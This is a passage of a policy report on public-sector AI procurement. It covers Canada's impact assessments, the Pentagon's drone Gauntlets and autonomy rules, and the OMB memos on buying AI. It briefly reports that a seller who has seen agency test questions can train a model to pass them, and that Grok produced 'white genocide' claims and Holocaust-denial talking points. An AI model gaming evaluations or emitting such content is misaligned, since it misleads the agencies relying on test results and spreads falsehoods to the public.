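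The main drawback of the checks is delay, and governments publish little about how long they take. Canada's requirements for a Level I system are light, so the burden is probably modest. It is heavier for a Level IV system, which needs two outside experts and Treasury Board approval. Delay can also harm the people the rules protect. If the unemployment model works as the department expects, delaying it keeps claimants who are owed money waiting behind reviews that change nothing.

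The more serious objection is box-ticking. Das and colleagues warn that Canada's register could turn accountability into "a performative compliance exercise", and the repeated answers in the unemployment assessment are an example of this. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the officials who run the questionnaire call it a work in progress, and they have lengthened it over time. More questions will not help much if the department marks its own answers. The Treasury Board could probably do more with two smaller changes, by scoring an unknown risk as high instead of low and by sending a random sample of Level I assessments to an outside expert.

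## Buying drones in large numbers, 2023–2026

While Canada and some U.S. states were adding checks to civilian software, the Pentagon was trying to buy unmanned weapons faster. Replicator, a 2023 initiative, aimed to field thousands of cheap systems within two years and fell well short. Since December 2025, the Pentagon has run competitions in which soldiers fly small attack drones and the best-scoring firms receive the largest orders. It ordered about 30,000 drones after the first competition and planned to buy about 60,000 more after the second. Descriptions from the makers and organizers suggest that a person still chooses the target.

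### Replicator and the drone memo

Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator in August 2023, seven months after she approved the revised directive on autonomous weapons. The goal was to field several thousand autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The systems had to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders would accept losing them. Hicks's staff mostly picked weapons that the services already wanted, such as the Switchblade 600 loitering munition, and found money to order more of them sooner.

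Replicator's deadline passed in August 2025 without a published final count, and press reports put deliveries in the hundreds. Unlike the one-third goals of 2000, Replicator covered weapons that firms already made, so the shortfall was probably due more to slow contracts and small factories than to immature technology. A second round covered defenses against drones, and its finalists were to demonstrate their equipment at a military exercise later that year (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon picks finalists for Replicator 2 counter-drone demo*).

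By then the new administration had its own plan. President Trump signed an order on drones in June 2025, and in July Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo, "Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance". The memo treated the smallest drones as consumables, like ammunition, and let colonels and Navy captains buy them without going through a central office. UAS Vision's *Pentagon Names Vendors Invited to Compete in Phase I* quotes Hegseth calling drone dominance "a process race as much as a technological race".

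The memo made it easier for commanders to buy drones, but American factories made few cheap ones. Hegseth called the removal of red tape a first step. *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (Lopez, 2025) describes the second step as expanding U.S. production and lowering prices until the services could pay for drones from their regular budgets.

### Orders first, factories second

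The Drone Dominance Program is the Pentagon's attempt at that second step. Officials announce how many drones they will buy and at what price, then hold a competition, called a Gauntlet, to decide which firms get the orders. Economists call this kind of promise an advance market commitment. Unlike the winners of DARPA's desert races, a Gauntlet winner receives an order for thousands of vehicles.

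The firms carry most of the risk. In the notice for the first phase, as BidNet Direct reproduces it, the government offered a fixed price only for delivered drones that it found acceptable. The orders are "other transactions" for prototypes, which fall outside the FAR. Officials planned four phases with about $1 billion from the 2025 budget law and later raised the total to $1.1 billion.

| Phase | Competition | Firms with orders | Drones | Price per drone |
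|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | February–March 2026, Fort Benning, Georgia | 11 | About 30,000 | $5,000 |
| II | Late summer 2026, Fort Carson, Colorado | 9 | About 60,000 | $4,500 for long range, $3,500 for close quarters |
| III | Spring 2027 (planned) | To be decided | About 60,000 | Budget of $450 million in total |
| IV | Fall 2027 (planned) | 5 in the original plan | 150,000 in the original plan | $2,300 in the original plan, later about $3,000 |

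The price has fallen partly because it excludes the munition, which costs another $3,250 in Phase II. At least 60% of the drones in that phase must come with one. A close-quarters drone with its munition costs $6,750, nearly twice the advertised price.

Phase IV also looks too large for the remaining money. Phase I cost about $150 million, Phase II had a budget of at least $300 million, and DRONELIFE reports $450 million for Phase III. *Drone Dominance Program Opens $32M Solicitation for Reusable Bomber Drones* (Smith, 2026) describes a separate $32 million round for reusable drones that drop bombs. That leaves at most about $170 million of the $1.1 billion, which would buy fewer than 60,000 drones at $3,000 each, even without munitions. The program could still barely reach its public goal of more than 200,000 drones, but it could not reach the 340,000 that officials first described unless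 Congress adds money.

### Getting into a Gauntlet

For the first phase, the Pentagon invited firms from the United States and its Five Eyes intelligence partners: Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Officials chose 25 firms from hundreds of written submissions. Soldiers then flew about 800 sorties over two weeks, according to Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*. Under the initial plan, reported in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon unveils Drone Dominance Program with ‘Gauntlets’*, officials would mainly score two missions, a strike 10 kilometers away across open ground and another 1 kilometer away in a mock town. Each drone would carry a dummy payload of at least 2 kilograms.

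Phase II was much harder to enter. The rules are in S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), which the Pentagon issued through a Navy-run contracting channel. A firm could compete in long-range strike, close-quarters attack or both. It had to pass three stages before the Gauntlet itself:

- An application, which officials marked pass or fail. The firm had to show recent production and list every part. Batteries and motors could not come from China or other barred countries.
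- A qualifier in June, at the firm's own expense, with its own pilots and at least 20 drones to expend. A long-range drone had to fly at least 10 kilometers. A close-quarters drone had to enter a building through a window and reach the next room, despite radio interference like that of a city.
- A paid order for 120 drones with munitions and ground equipment. A firm that missed the delivery deadline was out of the competition and lost the payment.

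sUAS News' *Ukrainian company General Cherry advances to the second stage* (2026) reported that 49 manufacturers took part in the qualifier and 19 advanced. General Cherry was one of them, so the field was no longer limited to the Five Eyes countries.

The 120-drone order is probably the best idea in the design. A small firm can build 20 excellent drones by hand, and an ordinary flying contest would not show whether it could build many more. The order also gave the firms about two months of practice at producing drones in quantity, which the Pentagon wanted them to do on a much larger scale.

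At Fort Carson, the firms had about three days to train the soldiers. The firms did not know the full scenarios beforehand and could not expect to help during them. In the long-range missions, soldiers had to find, identify and strike targets 5 to 20 kilometers away while jamming disrupted radio and satellite navigation. In the close-quarters missions, they had to clear buildings and attack targets for nearby infantry.

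*Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports a total of 1,858 sorties by 23 types of drone from 19 companies. Perennial Autonomy won the long-range category, ahead of Hyperscale, Neros, Skycutter and Swarm Defense Technologies. Neros won the close-quarters category, ahead of ORQA US, XTEND Reality, Vector and ModalAI. First place brought an order for 8,000 drones and fifth place an order for 4,000, so Neros, which placed first and third, received an order for 14,000.

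Officials reported that all 11 long-range finalists reached 15 kilometers, whereas only 24% of the drones in the first Gauntlet, six months earlier, had reached 10. This comparison overstates the improvement because the qualifier had already removed any long-range drone that could not fly 10 kilometers. Firms in the first Gauntlet had been admitted on written applications and had to do well at both missions with one design. Still, it was a real advance for every long-range finalist to fly 15 kilometers.

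### What the scoring rewarded

Officials scored Phase II on three criteria and kept the formula secret. The first was performance, including how fast soldiers could launch the drone, how accurately they hit targets and how much attention they had to give the drone. The second was the soldiers' own opinion of it, including how easily they could carry it. The third was the firm's supply chain and factory. Officials did not score price, because every firm in a category received the same amount. Each firm kept whatever it saved on production, but officials could use those savings to justify a lower price in the next phase.

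None of the named criteria covers how often a drone strikes the wrong object or how reliably an operator can call off an attack. Accuracy counts hits on the intended target, so it does not distinguish a drone that misses and lands in an empty field from one that locks onto an ambulance, which is a worse failure. The secret formula may cover some of this. A joint review board separately checks the munitions for safety, although a firm could use a munition with a waiver. For Phase III, officials added documents on software safety for armed drones, which are listed on *Drone Dominance*, a web page of NSTXL, the consortium that takes the applications.

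The jamming was also weaker evidence than it sounds, because test ranges face tight limits on the radio emissions that realistic jamming requires, limits that an enemy would not face. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II* reports that Lieutenant Colonel Leo Burkardt, who speaks for the program on testing, acknowledged the restrictions on test ranges.

The Gauntlets meet about half of the usual definition of operational testing. The intended users fly the drones in fairly realistic conditions, which is more than many weapons get before a large order. It is less clear that the testing is independent, because Burkardt's office, the Test Resource Management Center, runs the events, and he described the purchases as his own: "I'm awarding three to five per mission." The Pentagon had meanwhile cut the staff of its independent testing office.

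### How much the drones do by themselves

The basic weapon in these competitions is a first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers by watching video from its camera. Burkardt described manual flying as the minimum. Officials expect drones with autonomous features to do better, and they listed software that recognizes targets or locks onto one in the video, control of several drones by one person, and the ability to get around obstacles without a pilot.

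Neros says its Archer AI drone can "fly itself to an operator-selected target" (Terrill, 2026, *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition*). The pilot finds and marks the target, and the drone flies the last stretch alone, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Under Directive 3000.09 this is a semi-autonomous weapon, exempt from senior review. Perennial advertises "precise, autonomous engagement", which is too vague to classify under the directive.

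The officials' list also included software that lets a drone "continue its mission after the command link is severed". Such a drone is semi-autonomous if its mission is to hit a truck that the pilot has already marked, but it is an autonomous weapon if its mission is to search an area and attack whatever truck it finds. Like Israel's Harpy, the second kind fits none of the directive's exemptions. Officials encouraged this ability without separating the two cases, so a firm that builds the second kind could do well in the competition and then find that no unit may use its drone until three senior officials approve it.

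According to DoD ManTech, the Pentagon promised in June 2026 that its 200,000 drones would be "artificial intelligence-enabled", a phrase broad enough to include a drone that can only lock onto a marked target. CSIS finds that no military has fielded a drone that can carry out a whole mission alone, from planning a route to choosing a target, though Russia's V2U comes closest. In Ukraine, drones routinely use narrower functions such as target recognition and help with navigation, but a typical strike by one first-person-view drone still takes three to six people.

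### Deliveries

Deliveries of the first orders ran late. Firms had to deliver half their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. More than five months after the first Gauntlet, the 11 firms had delivered 13,440 of 22,320 drones, and only three had finished, according to *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026). These figures come from the program's tracking site, whose order total is well below the 30,000 drones that officials say they ordered. Inspectors had not yet accepted any drones from three of the firms.

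Roblin blames a shortage of parts. Russia and Ukraine build millions of drones a year with cheap Chinese motors, batteries and chips that American law bars the Pentagon from buying. Officials knew that American and allied suppliers could not meet the demand, and expected the orders to lead them to expand. In Phase II, officials tightened the rules on batteries and motors and doubled the number of drones. A late firm now loses 20% of its payment, and after eight months the Pentagon can cancel what remains of the order.

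Neros was the exception, delivering all 2,400 of its drones early, in July, and receiving a bonus order for 2,000 more. It had specialized in mass production before the program began, so its success is weak evidence that the orders can turn a newcomer into a manufacturer. The Phase II deliveries, due in early 2027, will be a better test.

### Ukraine pays for confirmed strikes

Ukraine bases some of its purchases on combat results. Units film their strikes and upload the video. After officials check it, the units earn points they can spend on drones and other equipment in Brave1 Market, a government-backed online store. In 2025 a destroyed tank earned 40 points. That year the government also doubled the points for killing an enemy soldier, from 6 to 12, so that units would direct more drones at infantry.

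American soldiers choose between drones at a Gauntlet for a few weeks every six months, on a test range. Ukrainian units choose every day during the war, so they soon stop buying a drone that a new Russian jammer can defeat. The points scheme therefore measures performance in combat, which a Gauntlet can only imitate. Unlike a Gauntlet, however, the scheme gives units a reason to chase the targets that earn the most points. It also gives more drones to units that are already good at hitting those targets, while a unit that spends a month holding a quiet road earns little. Officials have to keep adjusting the rewards to compensate.

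The United States could copy only part of it. The July 2025 memo gives commanders the freedom to buy drones, but they spend their ordinary budgets, and in peacetime they have no strikes to confirm. Results from large exercises could perhaps replace confirmed strikes.

### The case for speed

Hegseth's first argument is about cost. "We cannot afford to shoot down cheap drones with $2 million missiles," he said in December 2025, and he wants American forces to have large numbers of cheap attack drones of their own. The war in Ukraine is strong evidence that cheap drones matter. According to CSIS, they carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides.

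Burkardt said battlefield feedback changes what soldiers need about every 45 days, so a weapon that spends years in development and testing will be out of date by the time it arrives. The program was therefore "happy to get the 60 percent solution" and fix the rest later. Buying every six months also limits the damage from a bad choice, whereas under the older model the Pentagon might hold one competition and then depend on a single winner for ten years.

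This argument is persuasive for disposable drones that a person aims. If a $3,500 drone fails, the soldier launches another, and the buyer can drop the design in the next competition. The argument is less persuasive for very large orders of one model, because five months of deliveries span more than three of Burkardt's 45-day cycles, and the last drones in a batch may arrive out of date. It is weakest for software that selects targets, since an error can kill the wrong people. The parts shortage suggests that, for now, bureaucracy is not the main thing slowing deliveries.

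### Drones without the software to command them

CSIS argues that the Pentagon has concentrated on buying drones, which is the easy part. In its view, large numbers of drones are useful only if software combines their video, keeps them from colliding, assigns them targets and shows every unit whose drone is where. Ukraine has such a system, Delta, which volunteers started in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers and which grew one application at a time. Each U.S. military service is building its own version, and American drone makers supply control software that works only with their own products.

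The 60,000 drones in the Phase II order come from nine companies, with one set of control equipment for every 20 drones, or about 3,000 sets. Firms earned some credit for publishing the technical details that let other systems connect to theirs, but did not have to publish them. Burkardt was wary of imposing a standard control station because standards can hold back better designs. He was blunter about standard batteries, saying, "I'll get it wrong." Officials have suggested that Phase III may require drones to link to the map software that soldiers already carry.

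The criticism is strongest for long-range strikes, where drones from many units share the same sky. It matters less to a squad flying a few drones into a building. Burkardt's worry about standards is reasonable, but the Pentagon could require every seller to publish its interfaces without dictating their design. Publishing them would then be a minimum requirement instead of a factor for comparing bids, and an inspector could check compliance by plugging in another company's software.

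CSIS would prefer to put the missing software under the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which replaced Replicator in late 2025. DAWG began with $225 million. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for it, about 240 times as much and nearly 50 times the whole budget of Drone Dominance. Even after adjusting for inflation, that one-year request exceeds what the Pentagon planned for all its regular unmanned programs from 2007 to 2013. Some of the Pentagon's unmanned weapons are expensive. Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement* cites a pilotless warship up to 200 feet long, for which the Pentagon sought $1.1 billion in fiscal 2026, as much as the four Drone Dominance phases together.

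### A command for autonomous warfare

Hegseth has kept changing who is in charge of drones. In July 2026 he created a single manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the department's leaders (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On September 30 he announced a larger change, an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. It would have "service-like authorities", meaning it could buy equipment and develop its own forces much as the Army or Navy does. He aims to "fuse procurement with operations at scale" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

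A temporary team, Project Agincourt, has a year to set it up. Owen West runs the team while on leave from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that runs Drone Dominance. A memo of November 30 set the dates, which Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*:

- December 4, 2026: send instructions to the forces and tell the services to create careers in robotics.
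- December 31, 2026: consult Congress on the command's powers, including its power to buy.
- January 7, 2027: send the President a nominee for commander.
- October 1, 2027: begin initial operations.

Congress has to authorize such a command. If it does not act in time, West's team wrote, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", so the command could begin buying weapons under delegated powers before lawmakers have set any conditions. Combining the buyer and the user has the advantage that the people who choose a drone will have to fight with it. But the officers who most want a weapon quickly would also help decide whether it is ready, unless Congress gives someone outside the command the power to test and reject it.

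## The White House memos on buying civilian AI, 2024–2026

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells civilian agencies by memo how to buy software that uses AI. It issued two memos in 2024, under President Biden, and replaced them with two new ones in April 2025, under President Trump. A fifth memo, issued in December 2025, requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and politically neutral. The Trump administration kept most of the checks on high-risk uses but dropped most of the terms on safety testing of general-purpose models.

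*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law review article, calls such memos "intermediate instruments", which turn broad principles into procedures that officials can follow. The principles came from Congress and presidential orders. In December 2020 Trump signed an order on trustworthy AI in government, and Congress passed the AI in Government Act the same year. Together they required OMB to write guidance by June 2021. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) reports that OMB missed that deadline. Hickok's organization, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, was pressing for the guidance. The first memo came out almost three years late, after Biden's AI order of October 2023.

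Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office. On January 23, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14179, which led to the two April memos. On July 23, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which led to the fifth memo.

| Memo | Date | Subject | Main deadline | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-24-10 | March 28, 2024 | Using AI | December 1, 2024, for checks on AI that affects rights or safety | Replaced April 2025 |
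| M-24-18 | September 24, 2024 | Buying AI | December 1, 2024, for contracts involving such AI; March 23, 2025, for others | Replaced April 2025 |
| M-25-21 | April 3, 2025 | Using AI | April 3, 2026, for checks on high-impact AI | No end date |
| M-25-22 | April 3, 2025 | Buying AI | September 30, 2025, for new contracts and renewals | No end date |
| M-26-04 | December 11, 2025 | Buying language models | March 11, 2026, for new agency policies | December 11, 2027, unless OMB extends it |

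All five memos exclude national security systems, such as those for intelligence and military operations. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the April memo on purchases, does not require agencies to apply its rules to common commercial products that contain AI, such as a word processor that suggests text. The rules also don't cover AI that a contractor uses on its own initiative, so a consulting firm can write an agency's report with a chatbot without being bound by any of the AI terms. OMB told agencies only to consider requiring contractors to disclose such use.

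### Checks on high-impact uses

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), OMB's April memo on the use of AI, applies its strictest checks to *high-impact AI*. This is AI whose output is a main basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety. OMB presumes that 15 kinds of use are high-impact, including robots and vehicles that could seriously injure someone, medical diagnosis, identification of crime suspects, and decisions on benefits, hiring and dismissal. An official who thinks a listed use is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

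As under Canada's directive, a use can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. But an agency can still argue that the AI's output is not a main basis for the decision because its caseworkers rely mainly on the rest of the file.

The benefits chatbot described earlier would be high-impact if it told applicants whether they qualified, and probably not if it only explained the rules. If it were, the agency would have to do seven things:

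1. Test the chatbot before launch. If the developer keeps the model's workings secret, staff can put questions to it and judge the answers.
2. Write an impact assessment covering the chatbot's purpose, data, costs, expected savings and effects on privacy and civil rights. An employee who did not work on the project must review it, and a named official must sign to accept the risk.
3. Monitor the chatbot after launch.
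4. Train the staff who use its output.
5. Keep people in charge, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give applicants a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".
7. Let users and the public comment on it.

The assessment covers what an agency expects to save but has no section on jobs. The federal port grants and New York's law, by contrast, make job losses a reason to refuse money or limit a system.

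An agency that cannot carry out the seven practices must safely stop using the AI, unless its Chief AI Officer grants a waiver. To grant one, the officer must find in writing that meeting a requirement would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and may not delegate the decision. The officer must renew the waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. On paper, these rules are much stricter than the Pentagon's waiver of senior review for autonomous weapons, which has no time limit.

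The exemption for pilot programs is looser. A pilot must be "of limited scale and duration," and the Chief AI Officer must certify it, but OMB set no limit on the number of users or months. An agency could run the chatbot in one region for a year and call it a pilot. It would still have to apply the seven practices where practicable and let people opt out when possible.

Most of this came from the first memo, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which had two categories, rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, instead of the single high-impact one. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI*, reports that agencies had to complete an impact assessment before using either kind and end noncompliant uses by December 1, 2024, with extensions for agencies that could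 not meet the deadline. The National Law Review adds that rights-impacting AI needed further checks on fairness and discrimination.

The 2025 version does not separately require those further checks, though the impact assessment must still address unlawful discrimination. It also does not require agencies to tell people when AI has contributed to a decision against them. People can still seek human review, but an applicant who does not know that software was involved has less reason to do so. Canada's lowest-risk systems have the same problem.

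The change also moved the final compliance date back by 16 months. An agency with a noncompliant system in December 2024 was supposed to stop using it or obtain an extension or waiver. From April 2025, it had another year to document its compliance.

### Safety terms that applied for eleven days

The two administrations differed more on contracts. OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024) had detailed terms for "general use enterprise-wide generative AI", meaning a model that staff across several offices use for many purposes, such as a chatbot. The seller had to document how it trained and evaluated the model and what it found in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). OMB suggested nine categories of risk for these tests, including false content and information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Agencies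 could accept test reports from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The 2024 memo required sellers to show buyers their results, though it set no minimum score. It also required them to use best practices to prevent "toxic, false, illegal, violent, or otherwise harmful content". The memo thus imposed an early *alignment requirement*, a contract term about how a model itself must behave, more than a year before the order against "woke AI" led to another.

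These terms covered contracts from solicitations issued on or after March 23, 2025, 180 days after the memo. OMB rescinded the memo eleven days later, on April 3. Some agencies may have adopted the terms early, but OMB's requirement can have put them in very few contracts. The terms for AI that affected rights or safety took effect sooner, on December 1, 2024, and lasted about four months.

| Point | 2024 memos | April 2025 memos |
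|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment, testing and monitoring | Required for AI that affects rights or safety | Required for high-impact AI |
| Duty to stop noncompliant AI | Yes | Yes |
| Agency's right to test with its own data | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on training commercial models on agency data without consent | Yes | Yes |
| Protection against dependence on one seller | Yes | Yes |
| Notice to people after an adverse decision | Required for AI that affects rights | No equivalent |
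| Seller reports serious incidents | Within 72 hours, or as severity requires | No equivalent |
| Safety-test documents for general-purpose models | Required | No equivalent |
| Marking of realistic AI images, audio and video | Required for general-purpose models | No equivalent |
| Data on energy use | Agencies should consider it | No equivalent |

The surviving terms mostly protect the agency as a customer, letting it test what it buys, keep its data out of the seller's next model and change sellers without paying too much. Most of the terms that disappeared concerned people outside the contract. An agency has its own reasons to insist on terms that protect it, but it might not bargain for terms that concern outsiders unless someone requires it to.

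Under the 2024 memo, contracts could not prohibit agencies from disclosing test results. The 2025 memo protects only the right to disclose them "internally", so a seller can now insist that the results be kept from the public. The 2025 memo is a little stronger on keeping the agency's test questions from the seller, because it drops the 2024 qualification "to the extent practicable". This matters because a seller that has seen the questions can train its model to pass.

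### From managing risk to speeding adoption

The White House's *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024) put managing risk first among the aims of the 2024 purchase memo, ahead of competition. MeriTalk reported that OMB's Jason Miller argued that because the government is the largest single buyer in the economy, its purchasing decisions "can have far reaching implications". That is an argument for using federal contracts to influence what sellers offer everyone.

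The officials who replaced the memos described a different problem, a "widening gap" in the adoption of AI, which Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed on unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement (White House, 2025). The April 2025 memos told agencies to remove such barriers and to let officials accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level". Agencies also had to maximize their use of AI developed and produced in the United States. This requirement resembles the 2006 preference for unmanned systems, since OMB did not define an American model or require anyone to justify choosing a foreign one.

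A White House fact sheet, which the Benton Institute's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* reproduces, claimed that the new policies "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction". Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* concluded nearly the opposite. Brookings is closer to the truth about the memos on AI use, which have the same structure and most of the same checks, but the fact sheet is more accurate about purchases of general-purpose models.

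The shift in tone probably also affected agencies' behavior. A Chief AI Officer decides whether a use is high-impact and whether to grant a waiver, and is likely to be more lenient when told to accelerate adoption than when told to manage risk. The Federation of American Scientists describes the 2025 approach as more flexible and agency-driven. It had also found that agencies and sellers struggled to tell when in a purchase to do the assessments. An agency that writes the impact assessment after signing the contract can still refuse to use the product, but it has lost its best chance to change the terms.

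### Truthful and neutral by contract

The fifth memo, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), applies to any large language model that an agency buys, alone or inside another product. Models that an agency gets under a free open-source license are exempt, although OMB tells agencies to examine them before use. The contract must require compliance with two principles from the July 2025 order:

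- **Truth-seeking.** The model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** The model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

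Hickok doubts that a language model can meet the first principle, because in her view it reproduces patterns in its training data and cannot establish facts. This is too pessimistic, and it also matters little to a buyer, who can count a model's correct answers without knowing how the model arrived at them. Questions on which the government and independent experts disagree are harder to test, because a test needs an answer key and OMB did not decide who writes it.

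Neutrality can also be partly tested. In a prompt-pair test, an evaluator makes the same request twice with the politics reversed, such as for a critical speech about a senator from each party, and compares the answers. A model that writes one speech and refuses the other fails. But OMB set no limit on how many pairs a model may fail, whereas the 1993 order on computers was easy to check because it set a 30-watt limit.

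The exception for judgments that users can readily see turns part of the neutrality principle into a disclosure rule. A developer that wants its model to take a position can probably comply by publishing the instruction that makes it do so. This is a sensible compromise because sellers can make different choices and buyers can find out about them. Disclosure does little about unintended bias, which a model can pick up from its training data. The principle's first sentence appears to cover such bias, but the ban on building in partisan judgments covers only what developers do intentionally.

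### What a seller must show

OMB requires agencies to ask for four things: an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way for users to send feedback. A card is a developer's summary of how it built and tested a model. Major developers usually publish all four already. None of the four has to include a test of truthfulness or neutrality, although cards often contain some scores.

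An agency may ask for more, particularly for a model that deals with the public. It can request bias tests and their methods, the developer's standing instructions to the model, the kinds of output its filters block, and any changes made to comply with another government's rules. Disclosing these changes could show whether a European or Chinese regulation had altered the product. The agency should not normally demand model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

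Hickok objects that sellers assess themselves and that complaints about bad output go to the seller, which has a conflict of interest. Both criticisms are only partly right, because agencies have duties of their own. They must set up a process for staff to report violations, though applicants and other members of the public have no such right. The April 2025 purchase memo also still applies to most of these contracts, so agencies must test proposed products as far as practicable. The objection is strongest for small agencies that have no one able to run the tests and will probably accept the seller's card.

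She gives the example of Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. In a later card, it acknowledged political bias but said little about what it had done to reduce it, and the card for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias". Her organization and others told OMB that Grok had produced claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and Holocaust denial talking points, and so did not meet the order's standard.

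Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told senators that the repercussions for selling the government a model that is not truth-seeking were "pretty harsh". By late March 2026 the administration had imposed none on xAI and was expanding its use of Grok, including on a Pentagon platform open to more than three million people. Hickok belongs to one of the groups that complained, and some military uses may fall under the exemption for national security systems. The civilian contract for Grok also predates the memo and may not include its terms. Still, the case is a poor sign for enforcement, because officials had specific outputs to examine and kept expanding Grok's use.

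### The Energy Department makes it a condition of payment

OMB told agencies to label the requirements as "material" to eligibility and payment, so that they could end a contract for default if a seller refused to fix a violation. The Department of Energy did this in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a letter to its contracting officers dated May 8, 2026. Tillipman cites the letter as an example of how a president's order can become a contract requirement without a new statute.

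The department's clause softens the truth-seeking principle. OMB's version requires the model to be truthful, whereas the contractor promises only that its system is "oriented toward" accurate output, and that it used "reasonably designed processes" to get there. The clause then adds duties that an inspector can check. The contractor must:

- test for political, demographic and viewpoint bias, with prompt pairs where feasible, and give the department summary results on request;
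- verify at least once a year that the system still complies;
- warn the department in writing before material changes to the model or its safety policies that are likely to affect accuracy, neutrality or safety;
- document known failures and fix repeated errors at no extra cost.

The department has to accept and pay for the product only if the contractor complies with the clause. If the contractor breaks the clause, the department sends a notice and sets a deadline for fixing the problem. If the contractor does not fix it, the department can withhold payment, switch off particular functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or terminate the contract. A large contractor may worry most about the performance record, because other agencies consult it.

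As with the chatbot certifications described earlier, the promises to test, report and give notice are probably easier to enforce than the promise that a system is "oriented toward" accuracy. The wording on bias tests calls for "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", so it is unclear whether the seller or the buyer writes the questions.

The letter settles the timing question that the Federation of American Scientists raised by requiring staff to complete an impact assessment before they issue a solicitation, or before award for small, simplified purchases. High-impact systems need the Chief AI Officer's written agreement and legal and cybersecurity approval. Solicitations should also set minimum accuracy thresholds, which OMB does not require, but the department leaves the figures to each program.

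The clause covers all kinds of AI, so it is broader in that respect than OMB's memo. But the letter applies only where AI is a predominant function of the purchase, and it excludes the contracts under which outside organizations run the department's national laboratories. Officials said they excluded these contracts because the principles are complex to apply to research. The exclusion is large because much of the department's most advanced AI work takes place at the laboratories.

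Applying the clause to every tier of subcontractor may be the hardest part to carry out. A reseller that signs the clause must get test results and advance notice of changes from a developer that may not want to provide them. OMB had warned that what an intermediary can supply will "depend on the willingness of the actual AI developer". An engineering firm with one Energy Department contract may therefore have to give up a product it wants in order to comply with the clause. GSA drafted its own clause in 2026, which could spare such firms some of this bargaining.

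### Inventories, waivers and missed deadlines

Each year, agencies other than the Pentagon and the intelligence services must publish a list of their uses of AI. At the start of 2025 the combined list had 2,133 entries, according to Hickok. Soon after Trump took office, officials removed it from AI.gov. OMB kept the yearly requirement, but the November 2025 deadline passed without a new list. By March 25, 2026, some agencies had posted their own lists, and those from the health and homeland security departments showed a large increase in the use of language models. There was still no complete government-wide list, but news reports suggested that the total number of uses might have doubled.

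The number of listed uses is a poor measure of risk, because one entry can be a tool for sorting email and another can affect thousands of people. Hickok mentions that the Food and Drug Administration reportedly uses a language model to support reviews of clinical trial protocols and to help choose which sites to inspect. Whether that is high-impact depends on how much weight inspectors give to the model, which a list of uses does not show.

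Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to put the seven practices in place and to publish their waivers or a statement that they had none. Hickok wrote nine days before that deadline, so her account doesn't cover whether agencies met it. The fifth memo required agencies to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026, but the Energy Department was late, issuing its letter eight weeks after that date.

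OMB can ask for evidence of compliance in "periodic accountability reviews", but it did not order outside audits. The reviewer of an impact assessment works for the same agency as the people who want the system. The Dutch audit described earlier shows why outside audits matter, because it found many systems whose risks no one had weighed. A small random audit would be more convincing evidence of compliance than an American inventory in which every entry looked compliant.

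### Chatbots for 42 cents

AI developers also offered their products to agencies at very low prices. In September 2025 xAI agreed to supply Grok to federal agencies for 18 months at $0.42 per agency. OpenAI had a similar deal for $1 that ran until August 2026. At those prices an office needs no new budget and has little reason to compare bids.

Checks on high-impact uses still apply at this price, but they look expensive because writing an impact assessment for a 42-cent chatbot costs far more than the chatbot. An office that wants the tool quickly therefore has a reason to describe its use as low-impact, or as a pilot.

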